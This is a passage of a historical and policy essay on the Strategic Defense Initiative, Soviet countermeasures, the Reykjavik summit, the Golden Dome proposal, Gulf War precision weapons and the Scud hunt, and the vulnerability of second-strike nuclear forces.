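In 1987 the American Physical Society published *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, a study of the lasers and particle beams in the programme. Its panel concluded that every candidate needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. The panel expected that, even in the best circumstances, learning whether such weapons could work and survive an attack would take a decade or more of intensive research.

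Congress's Office of Technology Assessment studied the whole system and concluded in a 1985 report that no defence could assure the survival of the American population if the Soviets were determined to prevent it. *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988) added that the system had a significant chance of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. Nobody could test the software under realistic conditions without a nuclear attack.

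These findings ruled out the shield Reagan had described, at least for many years. They do not fully refute the leaky-defence argument, since a system that could not protect cities from thousands of warheads might still stop a few dozen. But an American president who struck first would have had to rely on software that had never faced an attack, which is a good reason to doubt that SDI would have made a first strike tempting.

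In a speech in February 1985, Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, proposed a test of whether a working missile defence was worth building. The defence had to be able to survive an attack on itself and be "cost effective at the margin", meaning that stopping an additional warhead had to cost the defender less than adding it cost the attacker. If adding a warhead costs $10 million and stopping it costs $20 million, the attacker can cancel each improvement in the defence for half the money, and the defence produces a larger arsenal. The attacker has little reason to compete if stopping the warhead is cheaper. The Reagan administration adopted this test of arms-race stability as policy.

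A dispute over Brilliant Pebbles in 1990 shows how hard the test was to pass. Stein, Lewis and Lair re-examined the figures in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026). Teller and his colleague Gregory Canavan had argued that the interceptors were cheap enough, assuming that each had about 600 seconds to reach a Soviet SS-18, from the missile's launch to the release of its last warhead. But the SS-18's engines burn for only about 245 to 264 seconds, and an interceptor that arrived at 595 seconds would be too late to stop nine of the ten warheads from being released.

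The physicist Richard Garwin replied that the Soviets could also build missiles that finished burning in 100 seconds, with a weight penalty of only about 5%. An interceptor's reach is roughly its speed multiplied by the missile's burn time minus the time needed to detect the launch and release the interceptor. If the interceptor flies at 4 km per second and is released 30 seconds after the missile's launch, it can travel about 280 km before a 100-second burn ends.

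- Against a 245-second burn, its reach is (245 − 30) × 4 = 860 km.
- Against a 100-second burn, its reach is (100 − 30) × 4 = 280 km.

The area that each interceptor covers shrinks with the square of its reach, so the defender needs about nine times as many interceptors. The response would also have cost the Soviets money, because Garwin's missile carried one warhead and they would have needed many more missiles to replace the ten-warhead SS-18s. But the new missiles would also have been safer from a first strike, since destroying one would have eliminated only a single warhead.

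The interceptors did no better on Nitze's other condition, surviving attack. In a 1990 study, an analyst at Livermore, the laboratory where Brilliant Pebbles originated, found that small ground-launched anti-satellite weapons would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors. Stein and colleagues caution that the anti-satellite weapons Russia and China have since built probably cost much more than the ones he assumed.

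Soviet experts had reached a similar view of beam weapons early on. Shortly after Reagan's speech, the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated the Soviet defence industry, set up a panel of scientists, officers and industry representatives under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov. The panel concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. It could draw on Soviet experience, including a large laser programme for missile defence that had failed in 1978. Yet Soviet studies also recommended continuing the research, and the defence industry could quote that recommendation when it asked for money.

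### Slow recognition and the war scare of 1983

Within days of Reagan's speech, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused the United States of trying to remove the Soviet ability to retaliate. Soviet planning moved much more slowly. Podvig found that none of the roughly 20 meetings on the Military-Industrial Commission's agenda for the third quarter of 1983 concerned SDI, which is understandable because Reagan did not formally establish the program until January 1984. In August 1983, Moscow proposed a treaty banning space weapons and suspended its own anti-satellite tests, but both steps continued earlier Soviet policy.

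This timing matters for a separate dispute about whether Soviet leaders expected an American attack in 1983. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began Operation RYaN, in which officers abroad looked for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, such as lights burning late in government offices. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and later that month a Soviet satellite system gave a false warning of incoming American missiles. In November NATO held Able Archer, a command exercise in which staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, reported that Moscow was seriously alarmed.

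American officials disagreed about whether Soviet leaders really feared war. In a May 1984 estimate, intelligence analysts concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war and that much of the alarm was propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that conclusion overconfident in its 1990 review, *The Soviet "War Scare"*. The board pointed especially to Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland that had gone on heightened alert during Able Archer, and thought the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger".

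In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles used Eastern bloc archives to argue that the danger was largely a myth. He found that RYaN was still being built in 1983 and that Soviet officials recognised Able Archer as an exercise. Gordievsky's own account also weakens the evidence from RYaN, because he said KGB officers reported suspicious signs they did not believe in, to satisfy Moscow.

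The air alert is the strongest evidence of real concern, but armed forces often raise their readiness during a rival's exercises, so it does not show that leaders expected an attack. BDM's interviews with former Soviet officers support a lasting fear of an American first strike, but they do not establish that anyone in power thought one was coming that November. If Soviet leaders did think so, SDI is unlikely to have been the main reason, since Soviet planners had hardly begun to study it. The new American missiles in Europe, which began to arrive that month, were a more immediate threat. Kataev's papers contain plans for Moscow's defences to intercept up to 35 of them.

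### From copying the shield to defeating it

The Soviet defence industry saw Reagan's programme as an opportunity. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large groups of projects meant to provide, by 1995, the technical basis for a layered missile defence in case the country needed one. The leadership did not commit to deploying anything.

D-20 covered ground-based defences, including a new system for Moscow that was still in development, two planned successors to it, and short-range defences for missile silos, one of which would have thrown metal rods into the path of incoming warheads. SK-1000 covered space and included research on beam weapons, orbiting interceptors, space mines and weapons for striking targets on the ground.

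Most of these projects were older than SDI. SK-1000 also included almost every Soviet space launcher and satellite programme, even the Mir space station, probably because officials hoped that a link to SDI would protect their budgets. The documents therefore make the Soviet response look much larger than it was. Podvig thinks the response is unlikely to have added measurably to the strain on the Soviet economy.

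The July decision also accelerated Skif, a project begun in 1976 to put an anti-satellite laser in orbit. No suitable laser was ready, so the industry prepared a large test spacecraft, Skif-DM, without one. By early 1987 Soviet leaders were trying to negotiate limits on space weapons, and a state commission cancelled the experiments that resembled weapons tests. The rocket lifted off on 15 May 1987 and worked well, but a fault in Skif-DM's guidance sent the spacecraft into the Pacific. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

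Moscow had meanwhile turned to cheaper methods. On 14 October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit with Reagan, the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, asked for proposals to defeat an American shield. From these proposals, the leadership approved another pair of programmes in the summer of 1987. Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") aimed to get missiles through the defences, and Kontseptsiya-R ("Concept R") aimed to destroy the satellites those defences relied on.

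The missile designers proposed faster-burning engines, heat-absorbing coatings, decoys and manoeuvrable warheads. They also suggested rotating missiles in flight so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. In the most unusual design, an SS-18 would carry eight separate second stages, so that one target would become eight while the engines were still burning. Most of these measures used proven technology.

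According to Podvig (2013), the Soviets estimated that countermeasures would cost no more than 5% as much as their own version of SDI. In his longer study, however, the estimate covers only Kontseptsiya-R, the anti-satellite half, which would cost about 5% as much as D-20 and less than 1% as much as SK-1000. The unrelated space projects inflated the total for SK-1000. Nitze's test also compares the attacker's costs with the defender's, whereas the Soviet figures compare two Soviet programmes. The figures clearly show why Moscow preferred countermeasures to a shield of its own, but they are weaker evidence that it could have afforded to defeat an American one.

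The Soviets never installed the Protivodeystviye measures on their missiles. The measures were contingency plans, to be used if arms reductions failed or the United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Soviet missiles were also in the middle of a modernisation cycle, so major changes had to wait for the next generation in the mid-1990s, but this slow cycle did not harm the Soviets because SDI was developing even more slowly.

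Some of the Soviet missile work outlasted both SDI and the Soviet Union. The Topol-M, which Russia first deployed in 1997, grew out of a missile project of the late 1980s. Soviet engineers twice flew a gliding warhead in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004, this time in response to new American defences. SDI gave Soviet designers a reason to improve their ballistic missiles, although its supporters had hoped it would persuade Moscow that such missiles were a poor investment.

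### Lasers as offensive weapons

Soviet leaders' strong objections to SDI are puzzling if countermeasures were so cheap. The leaky-defence argument is one explanation. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, adds that many Soviet officials feared the lasers would be used to attack the ground, a fear that American historians had largely missed.

Soviet negotiators usually spoke of "space-strike weapons", which included devices for hitting targets on Earth. In June 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote to Reagan that the United States was really developing an offensive weapon. He asked what difference it made whether a disarming first strike came from missiles or lasers, except that lasers could carry it out almost instantly. A beam from orbit would arrive without the few minutes' warning that a missile gives, so the country under attack could not even launch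 on warning.

Some American scientists had reached similar conclusions, so the idea was not pure propaganda. Teller had told Reagan in 1982 that beam weapons in space could devastate large areas of enemy territory. In 1985 Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, analysts at an American defence consultancy, calculated that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could set a city on fire within minutes. They argued that deterring such an attack would again require a threat to retaliate.

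The State Department asked a committee of the National Academy of Sciences for advice. In March 1986 the committee's physicists reported that lasers would be inefficient at starting fires and ineffective against missile silos, though they could damage aircraft or blind people over wide areas. They concluded that such weapons were feasible but much less useful than nuclear ones. Reagan accordingly assured Gorbachev at Reykjavik that SDI was not intended to attack targets on the ground.

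The committee's finding about silos means that lasers could not have carried out the disarming strike that Gorbachev described, so the danger to Soviet second-strike capability was much smaller than he suggested. Attacks on command centres and communications would have been harder to dismiss. Soviet planners judged American weapons by their capabilities and gave little weight to assurances about their purpose, much as American planners did with large Soviet missiles.

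Soviet weapons designers had an interest in encouraging the fear. Westwick traces much of the speculation to the Ministry of General Machine Building, which made missiles and spacecraft and wanted a programme to match SDI. One of its bureaus had already designed a battle station to strike ground targets. Yonas quotes a specialist at a Moscow institute who remembered "zealots" running in with projects and expecting to be "showered with funds". The same people were advising the leadership on the threat and hoping for money to counter it, as the US Air Force had done during the missile gap.

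### Reykjavik and the 1987 treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. They agreed in outline to halve their long-range nuclear forces and to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. By the last afternoon they were discussing abolishing all nuclear weapons within ten years. Gorbachev would agree to any of this only if SDI stayed in the laboratory for those ten years. Reagan insisted on the right to test in space, which he believed the 1972 treaty allowed. "It's laboratory or goodbye", Gorbachev said, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

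Gorbachev had received contradictory advice. Soviet scientists had told him the technology was weak, and in March 1986 he asked his advisers whether they should be less afraid of SDI. But in briefings for the summit, officials said that the Soviet Union was four or five years behind in space-based defences and that the Americans expected at most 0.1% of missiles to get through. They advised him to prevent tests outside the laboratory to give the Soviet Union time for similar work.

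Yonas suspects that Gorbachev was more worried about his own weapons industry, which was preparing to launch Skif-DM, and wanted an American commitment that would help him restrain it. Podvig also thinks that Gorbachev sought American help against his military-industrial complex. The cancellation of the Skif-DM experiments a few months later fits this view, but Gorbachev allowed the launch itself to go ahead, and Yonas's account of Gorbachev's thinking at Reykjavik is conjecture.

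Neither leader understood the technology well, and the restriction may have mattered little in practice. Yonas believes that his programme could have continued for years under a generous definition of "laboratory". Reagan and Gorbachev gave up a historic agreement because Gorbachev wanted to prevent tests that Reagan wanted to protect, although Reagan's engineers were not ready to carry them out.

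Early in 1987 Gorbachev separated the talks on intermediate-range missiles from SDI. In December he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating all their land-based missiles in that class. A popular explanation for the separation is that the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had just returned from internal exile, publicly criticised the link at a Moscow conference in February. Westwick doubts that one speech changed Soviet policy, especially a speech by a man who had left weapons work in 1968.

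Podvig gives more credit to the countermeasure plans, which made Soviet leaders confident that they could reduce their missiles safely. The dates do not fit perfectly, because the plans reached the Defence Council only in July, months after the separation. But some of the analysis was available in time, since a memo from January 1987 already covered what would happen if the United States abandoned its treaties after both sides had halved their forces. The link was also easy to give up in this case because Soviet intermediate-range missiles could not reach the United States, so a shield over American territory would not have affected their use.

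Historians differ over when Moscow stopped worrying about SDI. Podvig thinks the Soviets effectively dropped the issue at the Washington summit of December 1987, when Gorbachev called SDI a waste of money but told Reagan he could go ahead with it. Westwick points out that in May 1988 Gorbachev was still objecting to weapons that could strike the Earth from space. Moscow kept SDI linked to the talks on long-range weapons until 1989. By then the American programme was moving from lasers to Brilliant Pebbles, which could not attack targets on the ground.

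### Whether SDI helped end the Cold War

Some historians and many of Reagan's supporters believe that SDI confronted the Soviet Union with a technological race it could not afford and so forced it to make concessions. The Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis wrote that SDI may have done more than any other American policy to promote reform inside the Soviet Union. Lazzari (2008), in *The Strategic Defense Initiative and the End of the Cold War*, considers SDI a helpful but secondary influence and thinks Gorbachev would most likely have sought an end to the Cold War without it.

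The best evidence that SDI strongly affected Soviet policy is Gorbachev's warning to colleagues before Reykjavik that a new stage of the arms race would be "beyond our strength" and that the Soviet Union would lose it. He then offered large arms cuts in return for limits on SDI. Taken alone, this suggests that the Soviet government was bargaining under pressure.

The Kataev papers support a different reading. Moscow returned to arms talks in 1985 with much the same positions it had held in 1983, when it walked out over the American missiles in Europe. Podvig found no sign that Moscow ever considered giving up missiles solely in exchange for limits on SDI. Its leaders saw SDI as an obstacle to reductions they already wanted. The cost of military programmes did not become prominent in internal discussions until about 1988, after the main decisions on SDI.

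Podvig warns that Soviet cost figures are unreliable, and he judges the size of the programmes mainly by flight tests and deployments. These show where the Soviet Union put its effort, but not what its leaders feared they might have to spend later. Gorbachev was talking about that later spending, and his fear of a future arms race could have been sincere even though the actual Soviet response was cheap.

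Podvig concludes that SDI obstructed arms control. The evidence is strongest for the Reykjavik summit, where SDI was the stated reason for failure. SDI also helped Soviet officials who opposed reductions, because they could argue that no cuts were safe while the Americans were building a missile shield. It is less certain which agreements SDI prevented. Neither leader had prepared his government for the abolition of nuclear weapons, and the American Congress and the Soviet military might well have stopped it even without SDI. It is easier to imagine the two countries agreeing to halve their long-range forces before 1991, when they signed a treaty reducing them.

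The evidence favours Podvig over those who credit SDI with winning the Cold War, though it is consistent with Lazzari's smaller claim that SDI gave Gorbachev one more reason to negotiate. SDI changed first-strike stability very little because the United States never deployed it, but it weakened arms-race stability by encouraging better missiles and anti-satellite weapons. The surprise was much less dangerous than it first seemed to Moscow, because the countermeasures were cheap and the Soviets had years to develop them before any shield could appear.

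### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025 President Trump ordered a new national missile defence, soon renamed Golden Dome, that would include large numbers of interceptors in orbit. Its central idea is close to that of Brilliant Pebbles. Rockets are now much cheaper, and SpaceX operates more than 10,000 communications satellites, so launching thousands of interceptors no longer looks impossible.

Trump said in May 2025 that the system would cost $175 billion and be finished within three years. The general in charge later raised the figure to $185 billion. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system matching the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion to build and operate for 20 years, with the orbiting interceptors accounting for about 60% of the total. The administration has published few details, so its plan may be much smaller than the one the CBO costed.

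According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026), CBO's estimate assumes 7,800 satellites, enough to engage ten ICBMs launched almost together. Interceptors must orbit low to reach a missile in time, and the thin air there drags them down, so the United States would have to replace nearly 1,600 every year. The interceptor layer would cost about $720 billion, or $72 billion for each of the ten missiles. If the cost rose in proportion, stopping an eleventh would cost another $72 billion, far more than any country pays for an ICBM, so on these figures the interceptors fail Nitze's test.

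Stein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their own model, although they deliberately assumed a very low price for each interceptor. The United States would need at least several thousand interceptors against the about 320 silos in China's new fields under the best conditions, and tens of thousands under less generous ones. They found one apparently cheap option, a $4 billion constellation against Russia's new Sarmat missile, but most of the warheads would escape before the interceptors arrived.

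A defence that can engage ten missiles would make little difference to a Russian attack with hundreds. According to the leaky-defence argument, it would matter if an American first strike had left Russia with only ten or twenty, but that is very unlikely because Russia keeps many warheads on submarines and mobile launchers. China has fewer long-range missiles and more reason for concern, which may be why it is hard to reassure Beijing that a defence is meant only to stop North Korean missiles.

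Russia and China have objected in terms that recall the 1980s. The Congressional Research Service notes that in May 2025 they jointly accused the United States of trying to undermine their ability to retaliate. *Russia Warns West Against New Arms Race* (Cook, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy in Geneva warned in August 2026 of an arms race in space. In October a Russian foreign ministry official returned to the old fear of space-strike weapons, saying that Golden Dome would soon place them in orbit (RIA Novosti, *США планируют развернуть в космосе средства поражения, заявили в МИД*, 2026).

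Diplomacy has continued all the same. In November 2026, Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

Defenders of Golden Dome reply that Russia and China were building up anyway. Clayton Swope and Melissa Dalton of CSIS, a Washington research institute, point out in *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* that China has tripled its nuclear arsenal since 2020 and that both countries already develop weapons for use in space. They expect Moscow and Beijing to look for countermeasures, but do not see this as a reason to give up a military advantage. They also hope that Golden Dome will bring both countries to the negotiating table, though the Soviet record on SDI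 does little to support this.

China began expanding its forces well before Golden Dome, and Putin announced several new Russian weapons in 2018 as answers to earlier American defences. It is therefore too soon to attribute any change in either country's forces to Golden Dome. Because of this earlier work, however, both countries can respond faster than the Soviet Union could in 1983. Russia has tested separate propulsion for each warhead on a missile, so that one interceptor can't destroy them all, and both countries have tested weapons that destroy satellites.

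Stein and colleagues consider faster missiles and extra warheads fairly harmless to stability. They worry more about attacks on satellites, including attacks with a nuclear weapon that American officials say Russia is developing for use in orbit. Such a weapon could disable the interceptors, but it could also damage the satellites that warn of a missile attack. A government that lost those satellites in a crisis might conclude that an attack had begun.

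The interceptors may never reach orbit in large numbers. In August 2026 the head of the programme warned that it would probably end without additional funding, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that in November a Republican-led Senate committee cut deeply into the $17 billion Golden Dome request. Russian and Chinese planners must still decide what to build years before they know whether the interceptors will be deployed.

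## Precision-guided weapons: performance in war

Air forces have used thousands of precision-guided weapons in war, whereas the performance of the missile shield that alarmed Moscow in 1983 could only be calculated, because the United States never deployed it. Soviet and American officers studied the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, as the first test of a new way of fighting.

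### How the weapons find their targets

A laser-guided bomb steers towards laser light reflected from its target. The crew of an aircraft, usually the one that drops the bomb, points the laser at the target. A sensor in the bomb's nose detects the reflection and moves the fins. The method suits a bridge or a bunker in clear weather, but cloud, smoke and dust can block the beam.

The Tomahawk cruise missiles used in 1991 navigated by the shape of the ground. A radar altimeter measured the height of the terrain below, and a computer compared the measurements with a stored map and corrected the course. Near the target, an optical sensor compared the view with a stored picture. Iraq's flat desert had few features to match, so American mapmakers struggled to prepare routes, according to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a review by the US Congress's auditors.

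Satellite guidance avoids both problems because it works in any weather and over any ground. A receiver in the weapon calculates its position from the radio signals of navigation satellites, such as those of the American Global Positioning System (GPS). But satellite guidance only brings the weapon to a set of coordinates, so it will miss a target that has moved, and an enemy can jam the signals. The Navy added GPS to the Tomahawk after the war, and GAO noted that some experts already feared jamming.

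Accuracy can replace explosive power here, as it does against missile silos. By the same cube-root rule, a weapon that lands 20 times closer to its target can do the same damage with 1/8,000 of the yield, or 1.25 tons of explosive instead of 10,000 tons. The rule is approximate and applies to a single small target, not to troops spread over several miles.

*The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts 2013) gives figures for an artillery shell that show the same effect. An unguided 155-mm shell fired at a range of 30 km has a CEP of 260 metres and a lethal radius of 50 metres. A guidance kit costing less than $3,000 cuts the CEP to 30 metres. By the formula for silos, the kit raises the chance that a shell lands within 50 metres of its target from about 2.5% to 85%. A gun crew would have to fire about 75 unguided shells to have an 85% chance of landing at least one that close.

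Between February 1972 and February 1973 the US Air Force dropped nearly 10,500 laser-guided bombs in South-East Asia, and about half were direct hits. In 1975 a Pentagon research programme concluded that conventional weapons with a "near zero miss" could replace nuclear ones in many circumstances, but the Pentagon did not formally adopt the idea until 2001.

### The alarm before the proof

Soviet officers developed the theory further. Their country had built up a large advantage in tanks and other conventional forces in Europe. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, was among those who feared that new American weapons would cancel that advantage.

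Soviet writers called the danger a "reconnaissance-strike complex", which combined wide-area sensors, precision weapons, and automated command and control to link them. A radar aircraft might detect a tank column far behind the front, a computer would pass its position to a launcher, and a missile would release guided bomblets over the column minutes later. According to Watts, Soviet writers expected such systems to reach ten times deeper than Second World War weapons, and each shot to have a 60 to 90% chance of destroying its target, even a moving one. In May 1984 Ogarkov wrote that new conventional weapons could increase destructive potential "by at least an order of magnitude", bringing them closer to weapons of mass destruction.

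In 1978 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began a programme called Assault Breaker. It combined an airborne radar with missiles that could carry guided bomblets 100 to 120 km to attack armoured vehicles. By December 1982, tests in New Mexico had shown that the system was feasible. NATO adopted the general approach in 1986, hoping to stop Soviet reinforcements without an early resort to nuclear weapons.

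In one respect this should have helped deterrence, because a NATO able to hold its ground with conventional forces would have been under less pressure to use nuclear weapons. But weapons that could find and destroy tanks deep in the rear might also destroy nuclear launchers there, without the attacker having to use nuclear weapons. A commander who expected to lose his nuclear weapons to conventional attack would have a reason to use them early.

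Ogarkov was reacting to a demonstration and a forecast, since Assault Breaker had not been deployed. *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* judges that the Soviets understood the new technologies better than the West did but never put their ideas into practice. One reason was their lag in computing, which the CIA estimated at up to a decade. Watts goes further and attributes Gorbachev's retreat from military competition to this gap and the failing Soviet economy. His evidence establishes the technological lag and the later troop withdrawals, but not that the lag led to the withdrawals. As with SDI, Gorbachev had other reasons to want cuts.

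### Claims and findings in 1991

The coalition bombed Iraq for 38 days before a ground campaign that lasted 100 hours. Soviet analysts concluded that the Americans had joined reconnaissance, communications and conventional firepower into a single system for the first time. Watts thinks this overstated the American achievement. The Americans had most of the parts, but they could not yet find a fleeting target and strike it within minutes.

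GAO compared the strike records that the Air Force had compiled for its survey of the war with wartime intelligence reports on damage. It found that the Pentagon and manufacturers had exaggerated the performance of several weapons.

| Weapon | Claim | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| F-117 stealth aircraft, whole war | 80% of bombs hit | 41 to 60% of planned strikes hit |
| F-117, first night | Struck 37 important targets | Reported hits on 21 of the 37 |
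| Newest laser-guided bombs | "One target, one bomb" | An average of four bombs on each of 20 sampled targets, and never fewer than two |
| Tomahawk | 98% success | The figure counted successful launches, not hits |

The two overall figures for the F-117 differ partly because they count different things. The 80% figure covers only bombs that crews dropped, but bad weather and other failures left a scheduled F-117 strike with only a 75% chance of getting that far. If 80% of the dropped bombs hit, the rate for scheduled strikes is 60%. About a third of the reported hits also lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other records, and excluding them lowers the rate to about 40%. Anyone planning to disarm an enemy would need the lower kind of figure, because it also counts strikes in which no bomb was dropped. The 80% figure has nevertheless lasted, and Watts repeats it.

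Guided weapons made up 8% of the munitions but 84% of the cost. A laser-guided bomb cost more than $30,000 on average and an unguided one $649. A later Pentagon panel calculated that a ton of guided munitions typically achieved as much as 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones. For bombs of similar weight, guidance therefore saved aircraft flights and fuel but increased spending on munitions.

The audit has its own weaknesses. Intelligence analysts had assessed the damage to only 357 of 862 strategic targets, and aircraft often attacked the same target with both guided and unguided bombs, so the auditors could not always tell which had worked. They still thought the performance of the advanced weapons might have been unprecedented.

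Conditions were also unusually good. The coalition had almost six months to prepare, Iraqi aircraft hardly fought, and Iraqi forces made little or no use of electronic countermeasures. Commanders could protect their crews by keeping most aircraft at medium or high altitude, although this made the bombing less accurate.

The results depended heavily on the type of target. Iraq's electricity system had a few large, fixed installations that the country could not hide or quickly replace, and precision bombing shut most of it down within a night or two. But Iraq had dispersed and concealed its nuclear weapons programme after Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, and according to GAO, the Americans had identified fewer than 15% of the programme's facilities by the end of the air campaign. The Iraqis also moved nuclear fuel and equipment out of known sites, sometimes into nearby fields, so accurate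 bombs often hit buildings that no longer contained anything important.

### The hunt for the Scuds

Iraq fired 88 modified Scuds, which are Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. Coalition planners had hoped to prevent most of these launches by bombing the fixed launch sites in western Iraq during the first hours of the war. But Iraq used only truck-mounted launchers, and had probably dispersed most of them by the end of August 1990, more than four months before the war began.

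Aircraft then patrolled the launch areas. They made about 1,460 strikes on missile-related targets, but only about 215 were reported attacks on mobile launchers. On about 1,000 further patrol flights, crews bombed other targets instead.

The Americans had some warning that Scud launchers would be hard to find. In late 1990 they flew strike aircraft against a real launcher at night, and the crews found it virtually impossible to locate even with precise coordinates. During the war, patrolling crews saw missiles being launched on 42 occasions but located the target well enough to drop bombs in only eight cases. Iraqi units prepared their missiles faster than expected, avoided radio transmissions that might reveal their position, and drove away within minutes of firing. They also set out decoys, and UN inspectors could not tell the best of these from real launchers at more than 25 yards.

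Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, although Iraq probably started the war with no more than thirty-odd. American commanders publicly claimed 16, and Time reported that the Pentagon later conceded the damage was less than it had thought. Many of the supposed launchers were decoys, fuel trucks or similar vehicles. GAO found no confirmed kills. A few launchers may have been destroyed, but Iraq kept at least 19.

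The hunt did slow the Iraqis down. They fired 33 missiles in the first seven days, or 4.7 a day, and 55 in the next 36 days, or 1.5 a day, although launches increased again towards the end of the war. Pressure on the launch crews may explain much of the decline. Even a temporary reduction is useful against conventional missiles, but it would be much less useful against nuclear ones, because a launcher that survives a month in hiding can still destroy a city.

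The hunt for mobile launchers matters for deterrence because Russia, China and North Korea all keep nuclear missiles on them, and mobility protects those missiles only if an attacker cannot follow the launchers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* gives the Pentagon's estimate that a Scud launcher could travel five miles in ten minutes, leaving an aircraft to search 78 square miles, an area that would quadruple if the time doubled.

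Suppose an attacker uses nuclear warheads that each destroy any launcher within two miles. The table shows how many warheads the attacker would need to cover every place one launcher could have reached at the same speed.

| Time between last sighting and impact | Farthest distance travelled | Area | Minimum number of warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 miles | 20 square miles | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 5 miles | 79 square miles | 7 |
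| 30 minutes | 15 miles | 707 square miles | 57 |

An ICBM takes about half an hour to arrive. For an attack on 50 launchers, the last row implies at least 2,850 warheads, well over the 1,550 that the New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia each to deploy. Fewer would be needed if the launchers had to stay on a few roads, or if the missiles came from nearby submarines and arrived sooner. The calculation also assumes that the attacker loses sight of the launchers. Sensors that tracked them continuously and could redirect a weapon in flight would remove most of the problem, but the 1991 coalition had no such sensors, even though it controlled the air.

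### What China and Russia did next

In 1993 Chinese leaders issued a new military guideline directing the armed forces to prepare for local wars under high-technology conditions. Over the following decades China built a large force of accurate conventional missiles. Watts describes short-range missiles aimed at Taiwan, medium-range ones able to reach American bases in East Asia, and work on a version of the DF-21 ballistic missile to strike aircraft carriers.

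Lin, in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, writes that China drew lessons from American victories and set out to keep American forces, especially carriers, away from its coast. Chinese texts support the first claim. Watts quotes an official Chinese textbook from 2001, which says that advanced conventional weapons have a "strategic effect similar to nuclear weapons" without the political risk of crossing the nuclear threshold. Ogarkov made almost exactly the same argument in 1984.

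It is hard to say how much of its missile force China built because of the Gulf War. China was already developing short-range missiles in the 1980s, and it wanted to be able to threaten Taiwan regardless of events in Iraq. During a crisis in 1996, the United States sent two carrier groups towards Taiwan, which gave China a more direct reason to want anti-carrier weapons. The Gulf War probably had more effect on how China planned to fight than on the dispute over Taiwan itself.

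The link to China's nuclear forces is weaker still. The policy paper *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) expected China to roughly double its deployed force within a few years, from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. Fear of accurate American weapons could be one reason, but the expansion began almost thirty years after the Gulf War, and American missile defences or a wish for equal status with Washington and Moscow could also explain it.

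In the 1990s Russia could not afford to respond as China did. In 1993 it dropped the Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and its doctrine of 2000 allowed for nuclear use against a large conventional attack in a situation critical to national security. Lin compares this to American policy in the 1950s, when Washington relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army.

Russian officers were worried about precision weapons. According to a US Department of Defense paper, they regarded information technologies as comparable in effect to weapons of mass destruction. But Russia had also lost its allies in Eastern Europe, much of its army and most of its money, so it would have had reason to rely more on nuclear weapons even if every bomb dropped on Iraq had been unguided. The doctrine shows that Moscow feared defeat in a conventional war, but American precision weapons were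 only one reason for that fear.

If they did contribute, the result was awkward for the United States. Precision weapons had appealed partly because they would make NATO less dependent on nuclear weapons, but their success gave a weaker rival a reason to rely more on its nuclear arsenal.

Neither country matched the Americans quickly. In the early 1990s many American analysts expected long-range precision strike to spread fast, but Watts found that the United States still had a virtual monopoly on it in 2013. He argues that this was because rivals had less need to fight far from home, and because the hard part was the network of sensors, communications and commanders needed to hit moving targets. Missiles accurate enough to hit a fixed base had spread much more widely.

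### Whether second-strike forces are becoming vulnerable

The political scientists Lieber and Press made the best-known case that these technologies endanger nuclear deterrence. In their 2017 journal article *The New Era of Counterforce*, they argue that countries have protected their nuclear weapons mainly by hardening and concealing them, and that computers have weakened both methods. More accurate weapons can destroy hardened silos, and better sensors can find hidden or mobile missiles. They conclude that disarming attacks are becoming more feasible, which helps explain why nuclear powers still compete so intensely for military advantage.

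The argument is most persuasive on silos. Hardening already gave them limited protection in the 1980s, and weapons have become more accurate since then. Conventional weapons might eventually be able to destroy some silos, although a silo is a much harder target than the bridges and bunkers bombed in the 1991 Gulf War.

The argument about concealment has less support from war. The Scud hunt counts against it, but that evidence is more than thirty years old. Watts reports that American special forces later built a system that could find and strike individual Taliban and al-Qaeda commanders almost immediately. A person is a more elusive target than a missile launcher. But the Americans did this over many years and with little to fear from air defences, whereas a Russian or Chinese launcher would be deep inside defended territory. AI may make such launchers easier to find by sorting sensor data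 faster.

A country with mobile missiles can also respond cheaply by moving them more often, hiding them in tunnels or under cover, and adding decoys. If an attacker cannot tell 50 real launchers from 150 decoys, it must find and destroy all 200.

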